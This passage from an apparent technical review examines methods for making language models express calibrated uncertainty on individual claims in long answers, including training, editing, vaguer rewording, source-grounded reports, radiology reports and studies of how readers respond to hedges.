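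The benefit that Band and colleagues derive from calibration doesn't require hedges to be well placed either. Suppose acting on a wrong answer means a loss of 1 and declining to answer means a loss of 0.4. A reader with calibrated forecasts should act whenever the forecast is above 60%, and can work out the expected loss in advance. If every forecast is 70%, that reasoning is still sound, but the reader will act on every claim.

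In a test closer to this question, the trained models wrote biographies of 500 people, although they had never trained on biographies. Claude 2 split the texts into claims, checked them and assigned each a confidence based on its wording, using a list of phrases with values such as 0.75 for "likely" and 0.3 for "possible".

| Model | Correct claims | ECE over all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, trained for accuracy | 39.9% | 0.60 |
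| Llama 2 7B, after summary distillation | 44.5% | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 7B, after reinforcement learning | 46.8% | 0.27 |
| GPT-4, asked to state its uncertainty | 76.0% | 0.21 |

This evaluation scores every claim, and reinforcement learning still improved calibration. But giving every claim the same 47% chance of being right would have produced an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0, far better than the trained model's 0.27. The score also pools claims about all 500 people, so a model could improve it by sounding less sure about obscure people, without distinguishing between the claims within a biography. Band and colleagues report neither AUROC nor hedge precision, either of which would have helped show whether the hedges were on the uncertain claims.

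One of their sample biographies, about the racing car designer Rory Byrne, contains both well-placed and badly placed hedges. The trained model gives a 75% chance that he was a chief designer for "Formula 1 teams like Ferrari and McLaren". He worked for Ferrari but not for McLaren, so a single percentage covers a true claim and a false one. The hedge about his birthplace is sensibly placed, although both options given, Ireland and Scotland, are wrong, as he was born in South Africa. The model gives its highest percentage, 90%, to the claim that he won several design awards including the Loeb Award, which is a prize for business journalism.

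The biographies also became more accurate, although accuracy was not a goal of the training. Band and colleagues attribute the improvement to a larger share of less precise claims, which are easier to get right.

### A score after each sentence

*LoVeC* (first released in 2025) makes the model write a number from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A sentence with a 9 should be almost certainly true, and one with a 2 probably false. Unlike the one-question test, this scores everything in the answer. A fact-checking model rates how correct each sentence is, and the reward compares that rating *f* with the stated confidence *c*, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

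reward = average over sentences of 1 + [*f* log *c* + (1 − *f*) log(1 − *c*)] / *R*

The constant *R* keeps the reward in a convenient range, and another constant scales the whole expression. At a confidence of 0.9, the part in square brackets is −0.11 for a true sentence and −2.3 for a false one. At a confidence of 0.5, it is −0.69 for either. The penalty for confident errors grows faster than it would with a squared difference, which is appropriate for risky uses, according to the paper.

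The formula doesn't punish the model for writing something false, as long as the score is low. On its own, it would also reward a model for writing only obvious truths and giving them a score of 10, so the full reward has smaller terms for informative content and correct format.

For a given sentence, the reward is highest when *c* equals *f*. If half of "She was born in Bergen in 1902" is right, the best score is 5, and the reader can't tell whether the place or the year is doubtful. This would happen often, since many sentences mix right and wrong facts. The paper uses sentences as the unit because they need no splitting and are easy to read. Shorter sentences would reduce the problem, but the reward doesn't directly favor them.

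*LoVeC* trains models in two ways. In the first, the model writes several answers to the same question, a fact-checker scores them, and the model learns to favour those with above-average rewards. The second uses preference pairs, like LoGU's second stage. Both answers in a pair contain exactly the same sentences, but the better one carries the fact-checker's scores and the worse one carries random wrong scores. The model therefore can't learn to prefer the better answer by dropping risky content, as it could in LoGU. One weakness is that this method treats a random score just one point off as no less wrong than a score at the opposite end of the scale.

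The tests used Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, both from 2024, on three sets of questions with long answers. In one test, the models wrote and scored their own answers. In the other, they scored the sentences of a fixed text one by one, so differences in content could not affect the comparison. The paper reports that its method was better calibrated than existing methods in both tests, including on questions from outside the training domain, and ran about 20 times as fast as methods that compare repeated answers.

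The model writes its scores along with the text, which saves work at answer time. Training takes a lot of work because the first version needs a fact-check of every sentence in every sampled answer. The second version needs only one check per training answer, so it is more practical when fact-checking is slow.

### Rewording an answer after it is written

Editing leaves the original model unchanged. A program estimates how likely a claim is to be right, and a language model then rewords the claim to match. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, describe a method with four steps:

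1. Several language models rate how confident the original answer sounds. The ratings form a distribution, with an average μ and a measure of how closely they agree.
2. A formula adjusts the average to fit past accuracy: μ′ = σ(*w* × logit(μ) + *b*). Here logit(μ) is log(μ/(1 − μ)), and σ is the logistic function, which reverses it. The numbers *w* and *b* come from answers that someone has already marked right or wrong.
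3. A search finds the hedges whose usual ratings are closest to the adjusted distribution. The list of hedges comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash.
4. A language model rewrites the answer with those hedges.

The second step can correct how strong the hedges are, but it can't change which answers sound more doubtful than others. As long as *w* is positive, a higher μ always gives a higher μ′, so the AUROC stays the same. This matters if the original text has no hedges. Suppose every claim in the first Ellvand biography sounds 95% certain, and claims that sound that certain have been right 70% of the time. The formula would turn each 95% into 70%, and the editor would add something like "probably" to all ten claims, which is no more informative than one caveat for the whole biography.

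The method avoids this if its first step uses a better signal, and Yeh and colleagues also allow token probabilities or the agreement between repeated answers. The placement of hedges then depends entirely on that signal. They tested five open models, from Mistral 7B to Gemma 4 31B, on multiple-choice questions, reading comprehension and short factual questions. In the best cases on familiar material, ECE fell by 58% and their measure of faithfulness improved by 66%. By their definition, an answer is faithful if someone who trusted its wording would be little surprised by the right answer. Yona and colleagues instead use the term for agreement between the wording and the model's own confidence.

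None of these tasks calls for an answer with many claims, and models rated how confident the hedges sound. The study therefore shows that an editor can adjust an answer's tone to match a target. Editing a biography also requires this, but it isn't the difficult part.

LoGU's editing baseline hedges the 10% of claims with the highest semantic entropy. On biographies, most of these hedges were justified. But an average biography by Mistral 7B had about 46 claims, so it received only four or five hedges, and these covered about 14% of the errors. On LongFact, where far fewer claims were wrong, a smaller share of the hedges was justified, but they covered about a quarter of the errors. These shares are rough because LoGU used short questions to check the hedges and a fact-checker to find the errors. They still show the drawback of hedging a fixed share of claims whether an answer is mostly right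 or mostly wrong.

### Making a doubtful claim vaguer

An editor can also make a claim less specific instead of hedging it. If Ellvand was born in 1905, "She was born in 1902" is false, but "She was born in the first decade of the twentieth century" is true. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, illustrate this with a public mistake from 2023, when Google's chatbot Bard stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the very first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Without "the very first", the sentence would have been correct and still informative.

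Their method, selective abstraction, splits an answer into atomic claims and has the model state its confidence in each. For every claim below a threshold, the model writes a series of vaguer versions and rates those too. The program keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if none qualifies, and the model joins the results into a new text. With a threshold of 85%, it might choose between these versions of Ellvand's birth (the numbers are invented):

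| Version | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Born in 1902 | 40% |
| Born between 1900 and 1909 | 88% |
| Born in the early twentieth century | 96% |

The program would choose the second version. A hedge would have left the false year in the text, and deleting the claim would have removed the decade too.

Goren and colleagues measure a claim's detail by how far it narrows down the people it could describe. If births were spread evenly over the decade, replacing a birth year with the decade would admit ten times as many people, a loss of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. They plot the share of wrong claims against the share of information that remains. On five models and two sets of long factual answers, selective abstraction gave a better trade-off than all seven alternatives, which included deleting doubtful claims and having the model revise its own answer. The area under the curve, which is smaller when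 fewer claims are wrong at a given level of detail, was up to 36% smaller than with deletion.

The method relies on the confidence that models state for each claim. Bouchard and colleagues found this signal less accurate than counting the versions that support a claim. A better signal might therefore improve the results further, though it would still miss confident mistakes like the Svalbard expeditions.

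### A guarantee on the error rate

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, NeurIPS 2025) also makes claims vaguer, but it takes the confidence from repeated answers and adds a statistical guarantee. For each short question, Llama 3 8B gives 100 answers. A program groups them by meaning, starts with the most common group and adds similar groups until the set covers a chosen share of the answers. GPT-4o then writes a claim that fits every answer in the set and, if possible, none of the others. If 45 answers date Ellvand's field guide to 1951 and most others give nearby years, GPT-4o might write "in the early 1950s" for a set covering 80% of the answers.

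The remaining choice is how large a share to cover. Jiang and colleagues test each possible share on questions with known answers and keep those with error rates too low to be likely by luck. Suppose the target is an error rate of at most 50%, and one share produces 46% errors on 1,000 test questions. If the true rate were above 50%, the chance of a result this good would be at most exp(−2 × 1,000 × 0.04²), or about 4%, so the share passes at the 5% level. With 47% errors, the bound would be about 17% and the share would fail. The researchers use a tighter bound of the same kind, and testing many shares at once requires a stricter level.

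The guarantee holds only if new questions come from the same source as the test questions, so it doesn't extend to medical questions if the setting was chosen on trivia. The grader must also judge the answers correctly. Even then, the guarantee applies only to the average over all questions, so a particular claim, or all claims about one obscure person, may be wrong much more often.

The grader in these experiments was also lenient about detail. Its instructions count "Somebody wrote it" as a correct answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. This is reasonable for testing whether a vague claim is true, but it makes a low error rate weak evidence that the answers are useful. The leniency also affects the paper's comparison on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, where a small model beats GPT-4o but gives less specific answers. The researchers measured information separately and found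 that it fell steadily as the error rate improved.

Running 100 repetitions and several GPT-4o calls for every claim is expensive, so Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on about 3,800 finished examples to rewrite claims directly. When they applied it to claims from biographies, the share of supported claims rose with the level of confidence they requested, but their samples show that this rewriting can also have drawbacks.

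| Original claim | Rewritten for "somewhat confident" | Rewritten for "confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Kadegaon is in the Kolhapur district | unchanged | It is in a district of Maharashtra, India |
| Tadashi Imai died in 1999 | He died between the 1960s and 2000 | The date of his death is uncertain or not specifically known |
| Carl Rackemann played 10 one-day internationals | He played some number from 0 to 143 | He played a positive number of them |

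The first rewrite about Imai, a Japanese film director who died in 1991, turns a false claim into a true one. The second turns the model's uncertainty about the date into a false claim that the historical record is uncertain, when the date is known. The rewrite about the cricketer leaves almost no information about the total.

The trained rewriter receives only the claim and the requested confidence, not the 100 answers. It must base the amount of detail it removes on these, so it may learn to treat exact numbers as risky regardless of the model's confidence in a particular number. The guarantee also doesn't cover its biographies, because the researchers set the levels using short questions.

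### Placement, accuracy, fluency and cost

| Method | What carries the confidence | Accuracy of the claims | Effect on the text | Work for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band and colleagues | Words and percentages within the text | About the same on questions, higher in biographies | Frequent confidence statements | One pass |
| *LoVeC* | A number after each sentence | Not the main target | Sentences keep their wording | One pass |
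| Yeh and colleagues | A hedge chosen to match an estimate | The editor aims to change only the confidence | An editor rewrites the answer | An estimate, a search and a rewrite |
| Goren and colleagues | The level of detail, without a hedge | Higher, because claims say less | The model rebuilds the text from separate claims | Splitting, two rounds of ratings and a rewrite |

Whether confidence is attached to the right claim depends as much on the unit of text a method works with as on the method itself. Selective abstraction treats each atomic claim separately, while *LoVeC* can't distinguish claims within a sentence. Band and colleagues' model determines how much each of its statements covers, and sometimes gives one percentage for several claims.

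Vague wording reduces errors but, unlike a hedge, doesn't show readers what to check. A reader of "in the early 1950s" can't tell whether the exact year is missing because it was uncertain or because it seemed unimportant. An editor could combine the two approaches by writing "in the early 1950s, probably 1951", which keeps the best guess and hedges only the year.

Fluency is the least certain part of the comparison, because Band and colleagues asked their crowd workers about confidence and correctness but not about how the paragraphs read. A biography with a percentage in every sentence would tire most readers. A program can hide or colour *LoVeC*'s numbers without changing the prose.

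Training takes less computation than editing for a system that answers many questions. After reinforcement learning, the 7B model of Band and colleagues had an ECE of 0.11 on TriviaQA in a single pass. The base model reached the same ECE only when Claude merged eight of its paragraphs for each question. Someone who can't retrain the model can only edit its answers, but estimating confidence from repeated answers takes extra computation every time.

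These studies used different models, questions and scores, so we can't use their results to rank the methods by how well they match confidence to individual claims. Researchers could compare the methods directly by adapting *LoVeC*'s fixed-text test to use atomic claims instead of sentences and to compare right and wrong claims only within the same answer. A caveat on the whole answer would then score exactly 0.5, however well calibrated it was.

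## Do hedges find the weak claims in reports and answers built on sources?

No published study appears to have tested whether the hedges in full research reports or radiology reports mark the weak claims. The closest evidence comes from answers of one or two sentences, in which hedged claims were wrong more often than other claims, but most wrong claims had no hedge.

### From what the model knows to what the sources support

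When a model writes a biography from memory, UNCLE and LoGU call a claim doubtful if the model can't answer a question about it. That test doesn't suit text written from documents, because a model can correctly report a fact it never learned or repeat a document's mistake about a fact it knows. Abbasli and colleagues instead define confidence in a claim as the probability that evidence supports it.

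Suppose a model writes the Ellvand biography from a folder of invented documents.

| Claim | What the documents contain | Answers from memory | Hedge needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1902 | An obituary gives 1902, a parish register 1905 | Various years | Yes, the sources conflict |
| Studied in Copenhagen | University records list her | Copenhagen or Oslo | No |
| Field guide in 1951 | Only a bookseller's page gives a date | Various years | Yes, the evidence is thin |
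| Two expeditions to Svalbard | Nothing | The same every time | Yes, there is no support |

The Copenhagen claim no longer needs a hedge, although the model's answer would be uncertain without the documents. The Svalbard claim now needs one because a search of the folder would find no support for it.

A source can support a false claim. In May 2024, Google's search engine advised users to put glue in pizza sauce. Pham Van and Tran (2026) point out in *Don't Pick a Winner* that this advice was faithful to a forum joke the system had retrieved. A hedge therefore has to reflect the quality of the source as well as its content.

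Documents can also override what a model has learned. Pham Van and Tran took questions that a model could answer correctly from memory and added a wrong fact to the text it was given. Qwen3.5-35B then answered only 8% of them correctly and gave a wrong answer to 72%. Llama 3.1 8B answered 12% correctly and mostly declined to answer. Qwen would probably repeat its copied mistakes if asked again, so comparing repeated answers would not reveal them.

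### How accurate are claims with each kind of hedge?

Pham Van and Tran's benchmark, GRACE, gives a model a question and a small set of facts from Wikidata. Each question comes in four versions, in which the facts contain the right answer, lack it, contain a wrong answer instead, or contain both. The development set has 675 questions, or 2,700 cases.

The language model that writes the answer has no special training in hedging. Its hedges come from a longer procedure:

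1. The model lists what it knows about the question in short notes, and does this six times.
2. A small, separately trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true and labels it "I am confident", "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly".
3. The model reads the question, the Wikidata facts and the labelled notes. It then writes an answer in the form "According to the provided information, X. As far as I know, Y", with instructions to match its hedges to the labels.

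The results therefore show how well an ordinary model conveys another program's confidence estimates. The table gives the accuracy of the "as far as I know" claims.

| Wording of the claim | Qwen: claims | Qwen: right | Llama: claims | Llama: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
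| None of these | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

Accuracy falls as the wording becomes less certain. If the second and third rows count as hedges, 64% of Qwen's hedged claims were wrong, compared with 38% of all its claims. For Llama, the figures were 56% and 40%.

However, only 14% of Qwen's errors and 41% of Llama's carried a hedge. Llama hedged more of its errors mainly because it hedged more often overall, in 29% of its claims compared with 8% for Qwen. Ranking the four kinds of wording by accuracy separates right claims from wrong ones about equally well in both models (AUROC 0.62 for Qwen and 0.63 for Llama).

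About two-thirds of Qwen's claims had no specific confidence level, although the prompt asked for one. Some claims may have had no matching note, but Qwen probably also left out many of the labels it was given. "As far as I know" comes before every claim without a specific level, so it doesn't show which of them are less certain.

The labels also mix the probability that a note is true with how useful it is. The network converts its estimate *p* into a spoken confidence *c*:

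logit *c* = logit *p* + log *U*

*U* is 2 for a note that helps answer the question and 0.25 for a true but peripheral one. "I am confident" requires a *c* of at least 0.8, which a useful note reaches with a 67% chance of being true and a peripheral one with a 94% chance. "I believe" covers chances of 33% to 67% for useful notes and 80% to 94% for peripheral ones. This difference may help the model decide which notes to use, but a reader of the final answer can't tell which range applies.

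These answers are too short to show what would happen in a report. The hedges also apply only to claims from the model's memory, not to claims from the documents. Pham Van and Tran had first tried attaching the model's confidence to each fact in the documents, but this lowered their main score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, by 1 to 4 points. Low confidence could mean either that a fact was false or that it was unfamiliar to the model, so the model treated correct facts as unreliable. A model writing a report would also cast doubt on correct findings if it hedged every unfamiliar one.

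### When a document contradicts the model

In the same answers, the model labels whether the documents conflict with its own knowledge.

| Facts provided | Qwen: conflict flagged | Llama: conflict flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 12.7% | 14.2% |
| No answer | 11.0% | 12.6% |
| Wrong answer | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Right and wrong answers | 38.8% | 30.5% |

The flag often appears when a fact is wrong, but it is no more common when the answer is missing than when it is present and right. So it could mark a birth year in a biography that the evidence contradicts, but not a claim with too little evidence.

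When the facts were wrong, a plain version of Qwen gave wrong answers without a warning 69% of the time. The full method cut this to 11%, partly by making fewer errors and partly by flagging about half of the remaining errors. For Llama, the share fell from 26% to 14%. Pham Van and Tran did not test whether people notice the warnings.

A conflict between two sources doesn't show which one is wrong. The researchers measured how much a document changed Llama's predictions for the first word of its answer. When the document was wrong, the average change was almost the same whether Llama's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367).

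The right amount of doubt also depends on how reliable such documents usually are. Pham Van and Tran train a program to estimate the probability *P* that an answer taken from a document is correct, using data in which a quarter of the documents are right. For a collection in which a share π is right, they adjust the estimate:

logit *P*′ = logit *P* + logit π − logit 0.25

An answer that is 50% likely based on the training data alone would be 90% likely if three-quarters of the documents were right, and 25% likely if only a tenth were. So the same sentence could need no hedge when it comes from a reference work and a strong hedge when it comes from a forum.

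The adjustment is exact only if the original estimates are calibrated and the collections differ solely in their share of right documents. When the researchers moved from Wikidata facts to prose passages, the program for Llama gave its answers an average 49% probability of being right, but only 18% were.

### Research reports

Deep-research systems search the web and write long reports with citations. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) audited nine public search and research systems on 303 questions in August 2025. They split each answer into statements and had GPT-5 judge whether each listed source supported each statement. On 100 such judgements, GPT-5's verdicts correlated at 0.62 with those of human annotators.

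For the 168 questions on debated issues, a language model rated how confident each answer sounded as a whole, from 1 to 5. An answer counted as overconfident if it scored 5 and gave only one side of the debate.

| System | Statements per answer | Relevant statements without support | Overconfident answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 142 | 12.5% | 15.2% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 53 | 74.6% | 19.6% |
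| GPT-5 with web search | 35 | 58.9% | 16.4% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 30 | 97.5% | 5.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 37 | 90.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 24 | 53.6% | 11.2% |

Perplexity and Copilot had the most unsupported statements and the fewest overconfident answers. This is roughly what a reader would want across systems, since the least supported answers sounded less sure. But if an answer is cautious throughout, readers can't tell which of its claims are weak. *DeepTRACE* does not record which statements were hedged, so its data can't show whether any system hedged the unsupported ones.

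The support figures are uncertain. An unsupported statement can still be true, and about 15% of the source pages could not be read during the audit, some of which may have supported the statements. For GPT-5 Deep Research, the shares of relevant statements, necessary sources and supporting sources cited are all exactly 87.5%, which is an unlikely coincidence and may indicate an error in the table.

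If the figures are roughly right, the share of unsupported statements differs too much between systems for us to compare their hedge precision directly.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research systems should record which sources support each claim and how. Such a record would make missing support easier to find, and a writing program could use it to decide where to hedge.

### Radiology reports

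Radiologists hedge deliberately, so *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) converts their phrases into probabilities that let programs distinguish tentative findings from firm ones. *UR2-MLLM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counted 155,542 hedges in 276,778 chest X-ray reports from the MIMIC-CXR collection, about one for every two reports. Almost half were "likely", "may" or "appears".

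In an AI-written radiology report, "may represent pneumonia" can express two kinds of doubt. The shadow on the image may be ambiguous to any radiologist, or the model may have misread it. A model that learns its hedges from radiologists' reports learns mainly to hedge when the image is ambiguous. Someone checking its report also needs to know where the model is likely to be wrong.

Chen and colleagues trained a small model on such hedges, then taught it to look again at uncertain parts of an X-ray. For this second step, a language model rewrote sentences in the training examples, using a hedge from a fixed list in each one. The trained model overused a few of these phrases. "Appears" occurred 2.0 times per thousand words in the radiologists' reports, 4.3 times in the model's text after this step and 8.1 times after reinforcement learning. "Suggestive of" rose from 0.5 to 4.7. The model had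 learned to sound like a cautious radiologist, but it didn't necessarily hedge the claims that were uncertain.

Chen and colleagues also measured whether the model took a second look at the right X-rays, counting 35% of cases as needing one. Before reinforcement learning, the model looked again at 25.5% of all cases and 25.6% of those that needed it, about the same as random choice. Afterwards, it looked again at 51.6% of all cases and 64.3% of those that needed it. About 44% of its second looks were then at cases that needed one, compared with 35% for random choice. Because the researchers infer uncertainty from radiologists' wording, the test measures how well the model's second looks match radiologists' doubts, not how well they find the model's errors.

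Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, come closer to testing whether hedges fall on the weak claims. Their model, based on MedGemma 4B, gives each sentence of a chest X-ray report a confidence score from 0 to 10 and learns from rewards much as *LoVeC*'s models do. Here, a finding counts as correct if the radiologist's report on the same images supports it, and training changes only the confidence scores.

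Training reduced the expected calibration error from 0.44 to 0.24 and raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.63. The published counts also show what would happen if every sentence below a certain confidence level had a hedge. About 58% of all sentences had no support in the radiologist's report.

| Sentences treated as hedged | Share of all sentences | Unsupported among them | Share of all unsupported sentences |
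|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, confidence below 8 | 16% | 69% | 20% |
| After training, confidence below 6 | 27% | 72% | 33% |
| After training, confidence below 8 | 67% | 65% | 75% |

After training, the model marked many more of the unsupported sentences, but each mark was about as reliable as before. All of these marks were only slightly better than random placement. The marks are also numbers rather than verbal hedges, and the radiologist's report is an imperfect standard because radiologists don't mention everything they see.

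Three clinicians rated every sentence in 50 of the reports, but Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared those ratings only with one confidence score per report. That score separated reports whose sentences were all rated acceptable from the rest with an AUROC of 0.61.

### A test for full reports

A direct test could use the same procedure for both kinds of report:

1. Give the system a fixed set of sources and have it write a full report.
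2. Split the report into atomic claims, keeping each claim's hedge and citation.
3. Remove the hedges and have experts judge each claim against all the sources, not only the cited ones. The labels should separate conflicting, thin and missing evidence.
4. Restore the hedges, then calculate precision, recall and AUROC within each report, alongside the base rate.
5. Change one source, for example by removing the only page that dates Ellvand's field guide, and have the system write the report again several times.

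The last step would use GRACE's method of changing the evidence while keeping the question fixed. If the system hedges according to evidence, it should hedge or omit the guide's date when the page supporting that date is removed, and leave the other claims unchanged. A system that hedges dates regardless of evidence would write the same sentence with or without the page. The test would need several reports from each version of the folder, because wording varies even when the sources stay the same.

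In radiology, a later and more detailed scan can be used to check the claims in a report. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) paired 2,662 chest X-ray reports by human radiologists with reports on matching CT scans. It found that the accuracy of the radiologists' expressions of certainty varied considerably between diseases and between radiologists. If a model wrote reports on the same X-rays, researchers could check each claim it hedged with a phrase such as "may represent" against the CT findings, and compare its hedges with the radiologists' and with chance.

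## Do readers gain when hedges sit on single claims?

Marking single claims can help readers find errors if the marks are accurate and readers can check the marked claims. Most of the evidence comes from coloured highlights rather than worded hedges. No experiment appears to have compared two versions of the same long answer, one with a blanket caveat and one with hedges on single claims, and measured what readers believed and checked.

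### Ratings of hedged answers

For LoGU, Yang and colleagues asked three students with computer science degrees to rate answers to 100 questions from the biographies, LongFact and WildHallu. The answers came from four versions of Mistral 7B: the original, the original with an instruction to hedge, and two trained versions with target hedge shares of 20% and 60%. The students scored helpfulness and fluency from 1 to 5 and agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa was 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

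The students found the 20% version the most helpful, though slightly less fluent than the original. They rated the 60% version noticeably lower on both helpfulness and fluency. They also said that suitable hedges could draw attention to important details the model lacked information about, such as a birth date.

The 20% and 60% figures are training targets. The 20% model hedged about 25% of its claims in biographies, 18% in LongFact and 17% in WildHallu. The 60% model probably hedged well under 60% of its claims on some questions, because the training method could turn only wrong claims into hedges. With Mistral's average counts, a 60% target produces training texts with 60% hedges for biographies but only 14% for LongFact, where the original answers contained few errors.

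The helpfulness ratings don't show whether readers would catch errors. The students saw every claim already highlighted as correct, incorrect or uncertain, so they didn't have to find the errors themselves. They were also told that uncertainty is generally better than incorrect information on critical points, which favours a model that replaces errors with hedges. No version had the same number of hedges on other claims, so the ratings can't separate the effect of placement from the effect of having fewer errors.

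### What readers doubt without any marks

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied readers who had to find the doubtful parts themselves. Twelve daily users of language models each read a biography, an account of an event and a scientific explanation, all written by Qwen3-8B on topics that most people recognise but few know in detail. The participants highlighted whatever seemed uncertain and explained their thinking aloud.

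Participants marked single words, whole sentences and long passages, and often hesitated over how much to include. Some of their doubts were about how claims fit together. One participant noticed that a text described something as observed in 1054 and later as first detected in 1968. A hedge on either date would not have explained the apparent conflict between them.

Participants were often suspicious of exact dates, numbers, names and titles, as well as vague wording and sentences packed with details. On unfamiliar subjects, they tended to doubt everything. Some readers might therefore learn little from a hedge on Ellvand's year of birth, which they already doubted, and more from a hedge on a less suspicious claim, such as her birthplace.

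Participants wanted to know why a claim was uncertain, which sources supported it and what other answers the model might have given. They also wanted background on unfamiliar subjects. They did not want all of this at once, and several asked to see the most doubtful parts first. A hedge such as "I am not sure of the year" meets only a small part of these requests.

Readers planned different responses to different kinds of doubt. They would search the web for a date or a name, but ask the model to explain a vague statement. If a whole passage seemed doubtful, they rarely planned to check each claim and were more likely to ask for a new version or ignore the passage. This is a practical reason to hedge single claims, because readers are more likely to look up a date when the hedge is on that date than when it covers someone's whole "early life".

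### Spending five checks

Mei and colleagues built a tool, also called U-Lens, that highlights doubtful words, sentences, passages and relations in an answer. It lists them in order of priority, each with a card that explains the concern and suggests how to check it. For words, sentences and passages, a small statistical model sets the priority, using signals from the text's generation to estimate how likely each is to have factual support.

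Eighteen people each prepared two long answers for a teammate. They used U-Lens for one answer and a simpler display for the other, which labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both displays used the same statistical model. Participants could check only five items per answer.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on items without an error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
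| Correct judgements about the checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note for the teammate, from 0 to 5 | 2.75 | 3.59 |

The differences in time, wasted checks and note quality were statistically significant, but the difference in correct judgements was not. U-Lens helped people choose what to check, but there is no clear evidence that it helped them decide whether a claim was true. The sample was small, and some logs seem to be missing, because checks are counted in whole numbers and 18 people can't average 1.75 wasted checks, though 16 can.

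Participants said the sentence labels often marked too many sentences and left them to work out which part was wrong. Nine said U-Lens made the problem within a sentence more concrete. This supports marking claims instead of sentences, but U-Lens also ranked the items, explained them and recommended actions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of marking claims. The comparison also didn't include a blanket caveat or unmarked text.

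The marks were also unusually accurate. Nearly all of the five checks with U-Lens went to real errors. In UNCLE, by contrast, about 60% of the trained models' hedges fell on facts outside the models' knowledge, so readers guided by hedges like these would waste more of their checks.

### General warnings and marks on particular words

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a general warning and marks on particular words. In a pre-registered experiment, 400 people answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT) and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Bo and colleagues chose the advice so that it was right for about half of the logic questions.

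One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a sentence asking them to verify it, and a third saw red or pink highlights on words that GPT-4o had given a low probability. A fourth group got advice that did not state the answer directly. The table covers the logic questions where a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Advice | Followed it when right | Rejected it when wrong | Ratio |
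|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With a general warning | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| With highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |

The ratio is how often people followed right advice divided by how often they followed wrong advice, so a ratio of 1 means they followed both equally often. Only the general warning raised the ratio significantly. The highlights made people reject more wrong advice, but apparently more right advice too. They also made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

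This is weak evidence in favor of the blanket caveat. The warning's result (p = 0.04) was the only significant one among twelve comparisons of this ratio, and neither the warning nor the highlights improved the ratio on the bean task. The experiment compared the warning and the highlights with plain advice, but not with each other. Bo and colleagues also caution that people may learn to ignore a warning that appears on every answer.

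The highlights were also a poor version of a targeted hedge. Token probabilities reflect doubt about phrasing as well as content, so a word highlighted in red in a logical argument may be unrelated to whether the conclusion is right. Participants could not look anything up and could only accept or reject the advice.

Highlights worked much better in an experiment where people could check the highlighted detail. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), 120 people used a search tool based on GPT-3 to choose between pairs of cars by their ratio of cargo space to length. For some participants, the tool highlighted a measurement in red if the model gave it a probability of 50% or less. For others, it also highlighted more probable measurements in green.

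On the third pair of cars, the tool's first reply often contained a wrong measurement with low confidence. The right car was chosen by 26% of participants without highlights, 53% with red highlights, and 58% with red and green highlights. Accuracy on the first two pairs, where the tool was mostly right, was high in all three groups.

The improvement came mainly from further searches. Among participants whose first query asked for the whole comparison, those without highlights rarely asked a useful follow-up question, whether the first reply was right or wrong (2 of 19 in each case). With highlights, 5 of 24 did so when the reply was right and 15 of 31 when it was wrong. Targeted hedges are meant to increase checking in this way, where it is most useful.

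But Spatharioti and colleagues designed the task so that the error was marked as low-confidence and a further search would return the right figure. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a correct mark, and did not test errors that the model states with high confidence. It also had no group that saw a general warning.

Another experiment tested worded hedges that applied to whole answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of an invented AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, participants agreed with them less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Wording can therefore change what people believe, but this experiment did not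 test where hedges are placed within an answer. Band and colleagues' readers did recover stated confidence from whole paragraphs, but they had been told to look for it.

### Does an unhedged claim look verified?

The main objection to hedging single claims is that it could make the remaining claims look more reliable than they are. Someone who reads "born in Bergen, I think in 1902" may conclude that the writer has considered each detail and is sure of the rest, including the false claim about expeditions to Svalbard.

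Putting warnings on some false news headlines can make the unmarked ones seem more accurate. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed headlines to 5,271 people and attached warnings to some of the false ones. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them. But compared with a control group that saw no warnings, participants rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate. A second study, with 1,568 people, found the same pattern in decisions about which headlines to share.

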